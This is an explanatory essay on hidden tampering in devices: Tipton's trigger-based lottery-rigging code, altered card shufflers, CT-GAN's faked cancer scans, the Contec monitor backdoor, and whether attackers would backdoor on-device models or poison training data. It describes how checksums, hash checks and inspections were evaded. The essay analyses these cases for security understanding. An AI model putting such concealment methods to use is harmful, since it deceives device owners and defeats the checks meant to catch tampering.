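Eddie Tipton wrote software for the Multi-State Lottery Association, which built the computers that several American states used to draw winning numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) gives a detailed account of code hidden in three of those computers. The code took over a drawing only if it met three conditions:

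- It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year.
- The time was after 8 p.m.
- The day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.

When the conditions held, the code calculated two starting values from facts Tipton could know in advance, such as the machine's name and how many numbers it had to draw. Those values determined the winning numbers. At all other times, the machine produced random numbers.

Four drawings of Wisconsin's Megabucks game met the conditions, the first in December 2007 and the last in December 2010, out of about 314 in that period. Wisconsin had kept the retired machines in locked storage. A consultant, Herb Delahanty, recreated the conditions of the four drawings on them and got exactly the winning numbers. Two random drawings of six numbers from 49 match about once in 14 million times, so four matches leave no reasonable doubt that the code had fixed the results.

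Routine testing was very unlikely to find the code. On average, only about one drawing in 120 met the conditions, and its numbers looked as random as any others. To detect the code, a tester would have had to set the clock to one of the right evenings, run the same drawing twice, and see that the numbers repeated.

The altered file differed from the one the association had submitted for outside verification. Robert Rhodes, a friend who bought tickets for Tipton, told investigators that Tipton said he had compiled the code on camera while an outside auditor watched, and had substituted his own file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A checksum is a short number used to catch accidental errors, and is generally much easier to match on purpose than a modern hash. Rhodes's account is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than the test on the machines.

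Rhodes won the first of the four drawings, a $2 million jackpot that paid a lump sum of about $783,000 after tax. In 2010 he had second thoughts, played only some of the numbers Tipton gave him, and missed another jackpot.

A $16.5 million Hot Lotto ticket that Tipton bought in Iowa in December 2010 led to the scheme's discovery. The lottery refused to pay people who tried to claim the prize anonymously, and a co-worker eventually recognised Tipton in the shop's video, as Robinson (2022) recounts in *Man Who Pleaded Guilty In Lottery Rigging Scandal Released*. According to the legal database Midpage, the older Iowa machines had been wiped by then. Prosecutors at his first trial therefore relied on circumstantial evidence, including his voice on the recording and his access to the machines.

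Iowa's Supreme Court overturned that conviction in June 2017. It dismissed the tampering charge because the state had brought it too late, and ordered a new trial on the attempt to claim the prize. The ruling covered only the Hot Lotto jackpot, according to Fox Business (*Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*). Tipton had by then admitted to the wider scheme (KSL, *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*). That August a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years (Boshart, 2017, *Lottery scammer Eddie Tipton gets up to 25 years in prison*), and he left prison in July 2022. The Daily Herald reports that Tipton later claimed to be innocent, although he had told the sentencing judge that his code let him "technically predict winning numbers".

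Tipton's associates claimed rigged prizes beginning in 2005, and the code went unnoticed for about nine years. The attempt to collect the money led investigators to identify him in late 2014.

### Shufflers that reveal the cards

On 23 October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of 31 people over rigged poker games. They allege that the organisers used secretly altered shuffling machines that read the cards and predicted which player would have the best hand. The machines allegedly sent this information to an accomplice elsewhere, who passed it to a player at the table. Prosecutors put the victims' losses at more than $7 million. The best-known defendant, the basketball coach Chauncey Billups, pleaded not guilty that November.

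Joseph Tartaro, Enrique Nissim and Ethan Shackelford of the security company IOActive had demonstrated a similar attack in 2023 on a widely used shuffler, the Deckmate 2. The machine contains a camera that checks whether any cards are missing. The researchers connected a small computer to the USB port, altered the machine's software and obtained the order of the whole deck from the camera. When it started, the machine compared a hash of its software with an approved value, but the researchers could change that value too.

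Someone cheating in a casino would need to reach that port without being seen. In the private games that prosecutors described, the people accused of cheating ran the game, so they could choose and prepare the equipment. Their opponents had no chance to inspect it and no reason to ask to do so.

### Cancer added to scans, and removed

In *CT-GAN*, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues (2019) falsified CT scans, which are three-dimensional pictures of the body built from X-rays. They trained neural networks to add signs of lung cancer to a scan or remove them. Their program cuts a small block out of the scan, replaces its contents with a convincing image of diseased or healthy tissue, and puts it back.

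Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that researchers had added cancer to 30 and removed it from another 30. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of readings where tumours had been added, and missed it in 94% of readings where tumours had been removed. The researchers then revealed the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The added tumours still fooled the radiologists 60% of the time, and the removals 87%. These last two figures are rough, since each comes from three people reading five scans. The alterations also fooled a computer program that screens for lung cancer.

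The radiologists had only the scans to judge from. In a hospital, a fake tumour would probably lead to further scans or a biopsy, which could expose the error before treatment. Erasing a real tumour from a scan is more dangerous because the doctor then has little reason to look again.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could access its scans. They connected a small computer between the scanner and the hospital network in about 30 seconds, and could intercept scans because the hospital did not encrypt them on its internal network. The attack used the attacker's own neural networks and left the scanner's software unchanged. A digital signature added by the scanner would have revealed the changes to the scans.

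### One monitor, two readings

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that its firmware contained a backdoor. The monitor would try to contact a fixed internet address, download files from it and overwrite its own files with them. It also sent patient data to that address, which belonged to a university with no apparent connection to the monitor's users. CISA thought the backdoor was unlikely to be an ordinary update function because the firmware did not check the files or track versions. An intruder who exploited the backdoor could have made the monitor show false readings.

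Team82, the research group of the security company Claroty, examined the firmware and concluded that the function was more likely a badly designed feature than a deliberate backdoor, because the monitor's manual listed the same address as the one hospitals should use for their own central monitoring system. Team82 still considered the flaw dangerous, since anyone who controlled that address could send files to the monitor.

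The manual makes Team82's reading more plausible, since few people hiding a backdoor would print its address in the instructions. But the firmware is consistent with both readings, and inspecting the code cannot establish what its programmers intended. Either way, a hospital had to disconnect the monitor from the network. The US Food and Drug Administration said at the time that it knew of no injuries or deaths linked to the flaw.

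### Whether attackers need the model

None of these cases involved changing a machine-learning model in the device. This fits the view of many security engineers that attackers use ordinary flaws and rarely have any reason to touch a model. Flock's equipment, for example, had flaws that attackers could use without any mathematics. According to SimeonOnSecurity, the camera's Android software had last received security fixes in June 2018, although Flock had built that version in June 2025. The article also lists a related product, a computing box, that shipped with secure boot switched off.

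Research on models also supports the sceptics. Huang and colleagues conclude that many attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about what the attacker can already do. An intruder who meets those assumptions can often get the same result with less effort, for example by editing settings files, as on the Wyze camera. AI tools may even increase this difference in effort, because they also make ordinary flaws easier to find.

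The sceptical argument is weaker when the deception has to be selective. Editing the threshold on the Wyze camera cannot hide one burglar and still report all other visitors. To do that, the intruder needs a way to recognise the burglar. A separate program could do this, but a backdoor in the detector makes one unnecessary, and an inspector who checked only the code would miss the backdoor.

The argument also assumes that the attacker starts by breaking into the device. A dishonest supplier or somebody who posts poisoned training data may never get that access, and would attack through the model instead. Ordinary flaws therefore help predict what an intruder will do, but are a poor guide to what a supplier might do.

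### No confirmed case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of somebody altering the model in a device in use to deceive its owner. Researchers have demonstrated similar tampering by changing a camera's settings or a model running on a server. The lack of a confirmed case is evidence that such tampering is rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a case is to become public.

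Suppose that N separate attackers have each done this, and that each case has a probability d of becoming public. If the cases are independent, the probability that all of them stay hidden is

(1 − d)ᴺ

If each case has a 1% chance of being reported (d = 1%), ten cases would all stay hidden about 90% of the time, and 300 cases about 5% of the time. The lack of reports would therefore be good evidence that there have been no more than about 300 cases. If d were only 0.1%, that limit would rise to about 3,000. One altered model on a million cameras counts as a single case here, so even a few cases could affect a great many people.

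Nobody has measured d, but there are reasons to think it is low. Owners rarely have an approved hash to compare with, and investigators who find an ordinary break-in may not examine the model. Restarting the device can erase a change made only in memory. But attackers usually want to gain something from the deception, and a burglary or an insurance claim can lead investigators back to the device, as the lottery ticket did.

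The lack of confirmed cases does little to show which side is right. Sceptics expect none because attackers have easier methods, while people who fear hidden tampering expect none because successful attackers leave no sign.

Even deceptions that are eventually discovered can go unnoticed for years. The lottery code did for about nine years and Volkswagen's emissions software for about six. Many of the models now in home cameras and phones are newer than that, so a deception involving them may not have come to light yet, even if it eventually will.
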